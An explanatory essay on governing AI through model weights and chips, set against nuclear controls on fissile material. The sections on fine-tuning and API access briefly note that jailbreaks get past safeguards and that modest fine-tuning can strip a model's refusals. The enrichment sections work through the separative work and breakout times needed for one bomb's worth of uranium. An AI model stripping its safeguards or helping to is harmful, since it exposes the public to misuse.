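# Model weights and computing power as points of control, compared with fissile material

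## How model weights are made, released and run

A modern AI model is stored as a computer file containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model can turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output, such as an answer. Producing the weights of a leading model takes a very large amount of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Few companies can make these chips, so many proposals for governing AI focus on the chips. Advocates often compare them with fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. Weights complicate the comparison because anyone who has the file can copy it, and several companies now publish theirs.

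### Weights and training

A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described weights as the numerical values that a model learns in training to meet an objective set by its developers. Engineers also call them parameters. A language model's first objective is to predict text. Training starts from random weights. Software feeds the model passages cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Backpropagation then calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the true next token more probable, and the software adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. Later rounds use worked examples, human ratings or tasks whose answers a program can check to turn the text predictor into an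 assistant or a programming agent.

Producing a model's weights requires carrying out the training computation, because no engineer could write down the numbers from an understanding of the method alone. The computation only has to be done once. Anyone who then has the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating it. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, treats weights as the component that matters most for governance. Training code and data help an outsider understand or rebuild a model, but repurposing it depends mainly on access to the weights.

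### What training costs, and what running costs

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use, or 2 FLOP per weight. Calculating the corrections to the weights during training takes about twice as many, another 4 FLOP per weight. Training a model with N weights in use on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, while running the finished model, called inference, takes roughly 2 × N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. This rule of thumb gives the order of magnitude but leaves out some extra arithmetic for long inputs.

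Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, can serve as a scale. It has 2.8 trillion weights in all, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but it is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that a routing step selects only some of the weights for each token, in this case about 104 billion. Suppose that a developer trains a model of this size on 30 trillion tokens, a round number assumed for the arithmetic. Suppose too that each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip of the mid-2020s manages in practice. The rule of thumb then gives these magnitudes:

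| Operation | Tokens | FLOP | Equivalent time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 30 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 1,200 years |
| A modest fine-tuning run | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | about 35 hours |
| One long answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | under half a second |

A training run that would take 1,200 years on one chip takes about twelve weeks on 5,000 chips, or six weeks on 10,000. No developer can wait much longer than that when rivals release new models every few months, so training a leading model requires thousands of chips in one project. The chips also need very fast links, because they have to pool their corrections after each step before starting the next, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Training also takes more memory than running a model, since the chips must hold the corrections and various intermediate results as well as the weights.

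A single user needs much less hardware to get answers from a finished model. The chips have to hold the file, leave some memory for the conversation, and produce tokens at a tolerable speed. Real answers take longer than the half second above because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Four of Nvidia's GB300 chips are enough to run the most compressed version of Ergo, Amazon's 1.1-trillion-weight model, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

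This contrast between thousands of chips and a handful weakens when a model has millions of users. By the same rule of thumb, training takes as much compute as running the model over three times as many tokens as it trained on, or 90 trillion tokens in this case. OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to many different models, handles 25 trillion tokens a week, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). If all that traffic went to one model of this size, running it would have used more compute than training it within four weeks. NTIA qualified its own account in a similar way, noting that how much computing an actor saves by taking over a finished model depends on how much inference the actor needs.

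Fine-tuning is the same procedure as training, except that it starts from finished weights and usually runs on far less data. The 100 million tokens in the table are roughly the text of a thousand books, enough to teach a model a profession's vocabulary or a style of answering. Someone who wants to misuse the model could also use that much data to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some alterations need no new data. NTIA lists quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision; pruning, which removes some of the weights; and merging several models into one. It expected the gap between the cost of customising a model and that of training one from scratch to keep widening. It cited a projection by the think tank CNAS that training the most capable models of the day could need 1,000 times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

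Further training is not always cheap, however. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from an earlier model, Kimi K3, using large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, across hundreds of fields. It also replaced some of the model's internal layers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. This was a much larger job than the 35-hour one, although both started from finished weights.

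### How weights leave a developer

Developers chose to publish most of the weights in circulation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there gives one command that installs free software for running models and another that starts the model as a server. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes by IT之家's figure, which fits on a single large hard drive. Developers can also publish weights without a website. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no one party controls the distribution.

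Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes the file on. NTIA cites Meta's language model, which leaked online in early 2023. In a theft, an intruder breaks into the developer's systems, or an employee copies the file for another party. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft may add only one new holder. Publication or a public leak makes the weights available to anyone with an internet connection and enough storage.

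Once a model's weights get out, by whatever route, nobody can recall them. Hugging Face can take down a page, but people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means, and Özcan and colleagues describe releasing weights as irreversible. Publication does not guarantee wide use. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that material posted online usually remains obscure, and download counts support this. Of the public models on Hugging Face, 85.6 per cent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to a Hugging Face report that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Models above 100 billion weights account for only 1 per cent of all downloads of models of known size. But even a rarely downloaded model cannot be recalled if one person with a copy refuses to give it up.

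Open-weight releases share less than open-source software, which outsiders can inspect, rebuild and redistribute in full. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Recipients of such a release can alter the finished model but could not reproduce it from scratch, even if they had the chips.

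Most releases also carry a licence, and the conditions vary widely. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Such terms can bind a large business with lawyers and a reputation, but they do much less to stop a user who does not intend to obey them. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

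### Access through a company's servers

The leading US developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access instead. A customer sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers run the model and return only the output. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or close an account. Its control over what users do is imperfect, because some users word requests in ways that get past the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which can weaken the safeguards. The company can still cut off access in these cases because it holds the weights.

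A government with authority over the company can use that power too. On 12 June 2026, in an unpublished letter, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain export licences before making its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person. Anthropic had released them only days earlier. According to National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos was still restricted to approved US institutions when the article appeared later that month. For nearly three weeks, most of the world had no access to either model. If Anthropic had published the weights on the day of release, the government could not have used the same order to disable copies already on other people's machines.

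A developer can offer a model only through its API at first and publish the weights later. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Until then the company could have withdrawn the model from everyone, but since then it has been able to withdraw only its own service.

### The open-weight families of late 2026

As of early December 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The main families are Kimi from Moonshot AI, Qwen from Alibaba, GLM from Z.ai, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivative models, according to the Hugging Face report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). American families include Nvidia's Nemotron, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in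 August 2025, which Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* describes. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, as Shivam (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. National origin can be hard to assign, because most of the US open models above 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, through fine-tuning, compression or other changes, as 华尔街见闻 notes. Europe's best-known family is Mistral, from France, which Tech.eu ranks lower in capability. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November are available only through servers. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so a developer with an open-weight family may still withhold the weights of its top model.

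Proposals to govern AI through chips focus mainly on training, which uses thousands of them for weeks or months in a few places. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo have already been trained, and their weights are on a public website, which raises the question of what can still be controlled.

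## Why nuclear controls act on material

A nuclear bomb requires a design, skilled people, explosives, electronics, money and a quantity of fissile material that a few people could lift. Governments use treaties, inspections and export rules, together called the nonproliferation regime, to try to stop more states from getting the bomb. The regime concentrates on the material. The reasons are largely physical, and another technology may share only some of them.

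### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that every route to a capability needs and that a few parties can withhold. Controls on such an input last only if several further things are true of it, which gives five tests:

1. Necessity: every route to the capability runs through the input, and nothing else will do in its place.
2. Difficulty: making the input takes so much effort that a party refused it cannot soon produce its own.
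3. Withholding: few parties have the input or the means of making it, and they can decline to supply it.
4. Detection: outsiders can notice people making or moving the input, and can count how much there is.
5. No copying: a party with one unit cannot turn it into two without repeating the original effort.

Most of what a bomb programme needs fails at least one of these tests. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists physicists, chemists, computing power, specialists in materials and electronics, money and a test site alongside enriched uranium or plutonium. A programme can hardly do without physicists, but dozens of governments already employ them and no foreign power can take them away.

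A nuclear weapon needs fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and the reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. Uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 per cent of natural uranium, captures too many neutrons without splitting. A bomb-maker therefore needs either plutonium or uranium from which a plant has removed most of the uranium-238. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it from the spent fuel. Hydrogen bombs also need fissile material, because they use a fission explosion to start the fusion.

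Fissile material is also hard to make. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls its production the most difficult step in building a weapon. The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by a difference in mass of about one per cent. To do this, the American wartime complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

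Few states can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024), and the rest depend on them for fuel, so suppliers can attach conditions. For example, Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and takes it back after use, along with the plutonium that has formed in it (John Holdren, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, 2026).

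Nuclear material is easier to detect than the plants that make it. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and measure their radiation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps its accounts in kilograms. Klyman and Piliero write that a large movement of reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is also relatively easy to notice. How easily outsiders can find an enrichment plant depends on its technology, and newer technology has made these plants harder to find.

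Fissile material most clearly passes the test that it cannot be copied, whereas a bomb design can be photocopied. A state that gives another a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium has a kilogram less, and producing the material for a tenth bomb takes as much work as producing it for the first. Running a reactor comes closest to multiplying a stock, because it turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, but each batch needs more uranium, time in the reactor and chemical reprocessing.

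### The work of enrichment

Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into a rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge achieves little, engineers connect many in a cascade, which passes the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Wood and colleagues estimate that even with first-generation machines, gas reaches weapons grade after 30 to 40 stages.

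Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which have the dimension of kilograms. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed, in which a fraction f of the uranium is uranium-235, and divides it into P kilograms of product with fraction p and T kilograms of waste, or tails, with fraction t. No uranium disappears, which fixes the amounts:

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

The separative work is then

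S = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The physicist Paul Dirac derived V, the value function. It equals zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches purity in either isotope, so S measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it enters. The unit is useful because it tracks the cost of enrichment. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that S is proportional to the volume of material flowing through an ideal cascade, which is in turn proportional to the energy and capital required.

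Uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 contains about 25 kg of that isotope in every 28 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly one bomb's worth. If the natural feed is 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and the tails are 0.3 per cent, a plant needs 28 × 0.897 / 0.004 = 6,279 kg of natural uranium to produce those 28 kg, and it leaves 6,251 kg of tails. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass gives separative work of 49 + 36,076 − 30,676, or about 5,450 separative work units (SWU), which is 195 SWU per kilogram of product.

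For a product at 93 per cent with the same feed and tails, the formula gives 201.7 SWU per kilogram, close to the 202 that Holdren obtained from an enrichment company's online calculator. The choice of tails matters more than the last few points of enrichment. If the plant left only 0.2 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, the 28 kg would take about 6,400 SWU but only five tonnes of natural uranium.

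The work of enrichment is spread very unevenly across the process. The table shows how much work remains when the plant starts with partly enriched uranium, again with tails at 0.3 per cent. The last column assumes a small plant that performs 1,000 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 28 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work left | Time left at 1,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
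| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,279 kg | none | 5,450 SWU | 5.5 years |
| 4% | 679 kg | 67% | 1,820 SWU | 1.8 years |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 534 kg | 71% | 1,560 SWU | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 127 kg | 91% | 520 SWU | 6 months |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 SWU | 7 weeks |

Holdren also calculates that enriching uranium to 5 per cent, for reactor fuel, takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Most of the work comes early because natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and at 5 per cent only 19 are left. By then the batch has shrunk from more than six tonnes to about half a tonne, so the later stages have much less material to process.

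Some estimates of the saving are higher. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2004) estimated that a state starting from reactor fuel could make bombs with one-fifth of the effort. The two figures agree if a state that is in a hurry and has plenty of fuel leaves 1 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, known as the tails. The remaining work then drops to about a fifth of the total, but the state needs some 90 kg more fuel.

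Breakout time is the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. A first estimate is the remaining enrichment work divided by the plant's yearly capacity. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could perform 60,000 SWU a year, by the lower of the estimates that Holdren reports. At that rate, producing the 28 kg would take 33 days from natural uranium, nine or ten days from reactor fuel and less than one day from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. Real times would be longer, because operators have to rearrange pipes or feed the product through the same cascade again. Making the bomb would also take time, and Holdren says respectable estimates range from a month to a year. Inspectors care about stocks of low-enriched uranium and spare centrifuge capacity because both shorten breakout time, although neither is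 a weapon.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for weapons, which complicates the contrast Klyman and Piliero draw between nuclear technology, with its hard lines between peaceful and military use, and AI, which has none. Enriching to 90 per cent is still a recognisable step that power reactors do not require. Holdren estimates that one large reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which would be enough to produce 26 batches of 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* estimates that a plant of that size could produce enough for about twenty bombs a year, and notes that a civilian plant differs from a military one only in how the operator pipes the centrifuges together.

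### The Nth Country Experiment

Concentrating controls on material makes sense only if obtaining it is harder than designing a bomb. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how hard the design was. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun asking which unknown "Nth country" might come next. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified American records, has published redacted files from the experiment.

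Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use only unclassified literature and unclassified computing help from the laboratory. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no weapons designer could give away an answer through a facial expression.

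Dobson and Selden decided against a gun-type uranium bomb, the kind dropped on Hiroshima, although they thought it would have been much quicker to finish. They chose plutonium implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium, because it was more efficient and, they admitted, a more appealing problem. Two of their reviewers remarked that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

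The three had advantages that the original bomb-makers lacked. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on shock waves, explosives and reactors. They were also unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The need for such talent is a smaller obstacle for a government, which can usually find three very good physicists, than for a terrorist group. A more important limitation is that nobody built the device, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could work out a design on paper, not whether they could build it.

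The files also estimate what the rest of the work would have cost. A programme making five to ten weapons a year would have needed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kg of plutonium, which would have cost about $60 million then. Running them would have taken several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and some $10 million a year. Plutonium production was the major expense, while the design had occupied two or three young men at any one time.

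### What a drawing leaves out

Governments still classify bomb designs, but people who have built weapons tend to think written information is not enough to make one. In his briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled the post-war belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said that most technical people considered understanding much harder to transfer. Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. A machinist who has learned by feel how to shape a difficult metal has it, and so does a team that knows which of its test results to distrust.

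The most detailed case for the importance of skill concerns biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee a working weapon. Much depended on organisation and other intangible factors, which also held back the smaller efforts of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy adds to the difficulty because people in a covert programme cannot freely share what they learn. Microbes reproduce, so the material of a biological weapon can be copied, and the need for skill does more to slow proliferation than it does in the nuclear case.

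The evidence on uranium enrichment points the other way. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his count of fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp said that one part was still hard, which was knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thought Libya, and possibly Iraq, had lacked this knowledge.

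The need for tacit knowledge delays a bomb programme, sometimes by many years, but such knowledge is hard to control. Inspectors cannot count it, and a state can develop its own by letting engineers practise. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes outsiders' fear that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would spread their knowledge by moving in large numbers to states such as Libya and North Korea. That migration never happened, although those states were building nuclear programmes at the time.

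### Centrifuges for sale

The means of making the material did spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge drawings, took them home and used his European contacts to build the plant that produced the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya on the black market. Iraq suspected a trap and declined his offer. It relied instead on disaffected German engineers for its own version of an old Urenco machine, which it tested only days before the Gulf War of January 1991.

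Khan's drawings and parts gave his customers a start towards a bomb, but their own engineers and officials still had to do the rest, and progress was slow. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 and began testing a complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006. Diplomacy accounts for part of that delay, since Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 to January 2006, but it had already spent sixteen years on the work before the suspension. Libya had not got as far when Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme. Most of its equipment went to America, and the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* mentions parts that ended up at Oak Ridge.

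Even so, the centrifuge weakened the controls on material. Kemp, in the passage that Milan quotes, describes a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, fits in a high-school cafeteria, runs on one diesel generator and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Holdren gives 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU for modern commercial machines, so the 5,450 SWU a year calculated above would need an average of 60 to 95 kilowatts, which one diesel generator can supply. By his figures, about 110 such machines would be enough, though a state using machines like Iran's oldest model would need 5,500 or more.

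A centrifuge plant is very hard to find. The older technology, gaseous diffusion, used hundreds or thousands of large compressors and about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. Wood and colleagues put a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a restaurant kitchen or canteen, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. The centrifuge made fissile material easier to produce and harder to withhold, and made its production harder to detect. But a bomb still needed the material, and each kilogram still took the same amount of separative work.

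### The regime's record

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world in which fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear device, even though Livermore's two or three physicists needed only a library and some computer time to design one. No such group is known to have been able to make fissile material, so guarding the material may have achieved most against terrorists.

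It is less clear how much material controls have contributed to the small number of nuclear states. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quotes an early warning by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee that centrifuges had brought weapons-grade material within the reach of "not just a few but of many nations". If Kemp is right about the technology, Gore's warning was justified, yet most of those nations never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they chose not to. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but not weapons, and most states, in his view, value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon they do not urgently need. He would therefore shift effort from controlling technology to reducing the reasons for wanting a bomb. His argument is strongest for states that have such ties to lose. The difficulty of getting material can still delay isolated governments that want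 a bomb by years, and diplomacy needs that time whether or not Kemp is right about motives.

North Korea was such a government, and it got around the controls by both routes to the material. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, who soon found that the plutonium it had declared did not match their measurements. The accounting had worked as intended, since Wood and colleagues describe the purpose of such safeguards as timely detection, which leaves it to governments to stop what the inspectors find. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor at Yongbyon but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and exploded its first bomb, made with plutonium, in October 2006. By then other governments had known about the problem for fourteen years without finding a way to end it.

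Detection failed for North Korea's uranium program. Reports of North Korean dealings with Khan appeared in 2002, but Wood and colleagues wrote that, as of July 2008, outsiders had found traces of highly enriched uranium on some North Korean documents and had no evidence of a plant. The outside world learned of one because the North Koreans chose to reveal it. In November 2010 they showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 working centrifuges.

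In Iran the inspectors could follow the stock for longer. A leaked IAEA report put it at 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes of June 2025. In May 2026, with the United States and Israel again at war with Iran, Holdren wrote that nobody could say publicly how much of it Iran could still reach. A quarter of the original stock would be enough for one bomb without further enrichment. The full stock represented about 55,000 separative work units (SWU), most of a year's work for all the centrifuges Iran had before the strikes. Iran would have to start enriching from the beginning to replace whatever stays under the rubble.

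## Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling AI through its chips. It covers three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and the skilled people who work with them. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far a government may control the people who have it. Compute is the only input that Sastry and colleagues rate highly on all four properties they think make an input governable.

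### Four properties of compute

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading product of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. It needs a large industrial building, construction permits and a large power allocation. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. A large AI cluster is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which can make one bomb's worth of uranium a year on less than 100 kilowatts.

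Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. The holder can refuse a customer, lock out a hacker after discovering the intrusion, or unplug the machine. A chip busy with one computation is also unavailable for another. Algorithms have neither feature. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and capacity for exchanging data with neighbouring chips. From these figures they can estimate the largest training run a cluster could finish in a given time.

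The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 per cent of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip. By comparison, each dual-use good on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

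Chips therefore do well on four of the five tests of a chokepoint. They are difficult to make, a few parties can withhold them, outsiders can detect them in large numbers, and nobody can copy one without a factory. The fifth test, necessity, needs separate evidence. Since 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that a developer needs a great deal of compute to build the most capable general-purpose models.

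The computing power used to train a model is weaker evidence of dangerous capabilities than of general capability, because some specialised models need much less of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The 2023 US executive order on AI allowed for this by requiring developers to report general models above 10²⁶ operations, but setting the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone design a weapon.

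### Material or machine

Writers compare chips with nuclear technology in two ways, which lead to different controls. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". In their comparison, a chip factory corresponds to an enrichment plant and a chip to the enriched uranium. They add that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

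Sastry and colleagues draw the analogy differently. A diagram in their appendix compares making chips to mining uranium, and training to enrichment. In a footnote, they note that this is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is what they process. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The finished model then corresponds to the enriched uranium.

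Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because training does not use them up as a bomb uses up uranium. After a training run, a developer still has every chip and can start another run the same day, while the weights can be sent elsewhere over a network. An inspector who counted the chips before and after would find none missing.

Treating chips like fissile material requires an inventory, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe one. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declaration, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also verify that obsolete chips were destroyed rather than quietly resold. An inventory is a sensible tool for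 the main purpose, which is to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states.

If chips are treated as machines, what they are doing also matters. FLOP accumulate as chips run, just as separative work accumulates as centrifuges run, so AI has a rough equivalent of breakout time. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips could repeat the run in 46 days, a thousand would need 15 months, and a hundred would need almost 13 years. The loss of a hundred chips from an inventory therefore matters little for training. But the owner of a fully licensed cluster could carry out a forbidden run without moving any chips, much as the operator of a civilian enrichment plant could reconnect its centrifuges to enrich uranium to a higher level.

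Inspectors at an enrichment plant can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is, but they have no comparable instrument for a data centre. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside, so the owner would have to monitor the work and report on it. If the model is the real counterpart of enriched uranium, someone also has to guard the model. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

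However, chips are a better chokepoint than centrifuges ever were. Nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge, if Kemp is right, but very few could make a leading AI chip.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and one of Sastry's co-authors, borrows most directly from nuclear law. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That article forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state that does not meet IAEA safeguards. Members of the new agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of an International AI Agency. A state that later complied could start buying again.

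The agreement would grow in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would then establish a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a chip that goes missing. Auditors could check a random sample of chips, which would probably expose a diversion because a data centre fit for a leading training run needs so many. The third phase would add security features to the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the fourth phase. The main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so few governments would have to agree.

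Belfield thinks the threat of withholding chips would have force because they are hard to stockpile. Enriched uranium can be stored for as long as anyone needs, but a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, and a company that cannot buy the next generation cannot stay at the frontier. Obsolescence is less helpful to a government worried about a fixed dangerous capability, because a five-year-old chip still performs as many operations a second as when it was new.

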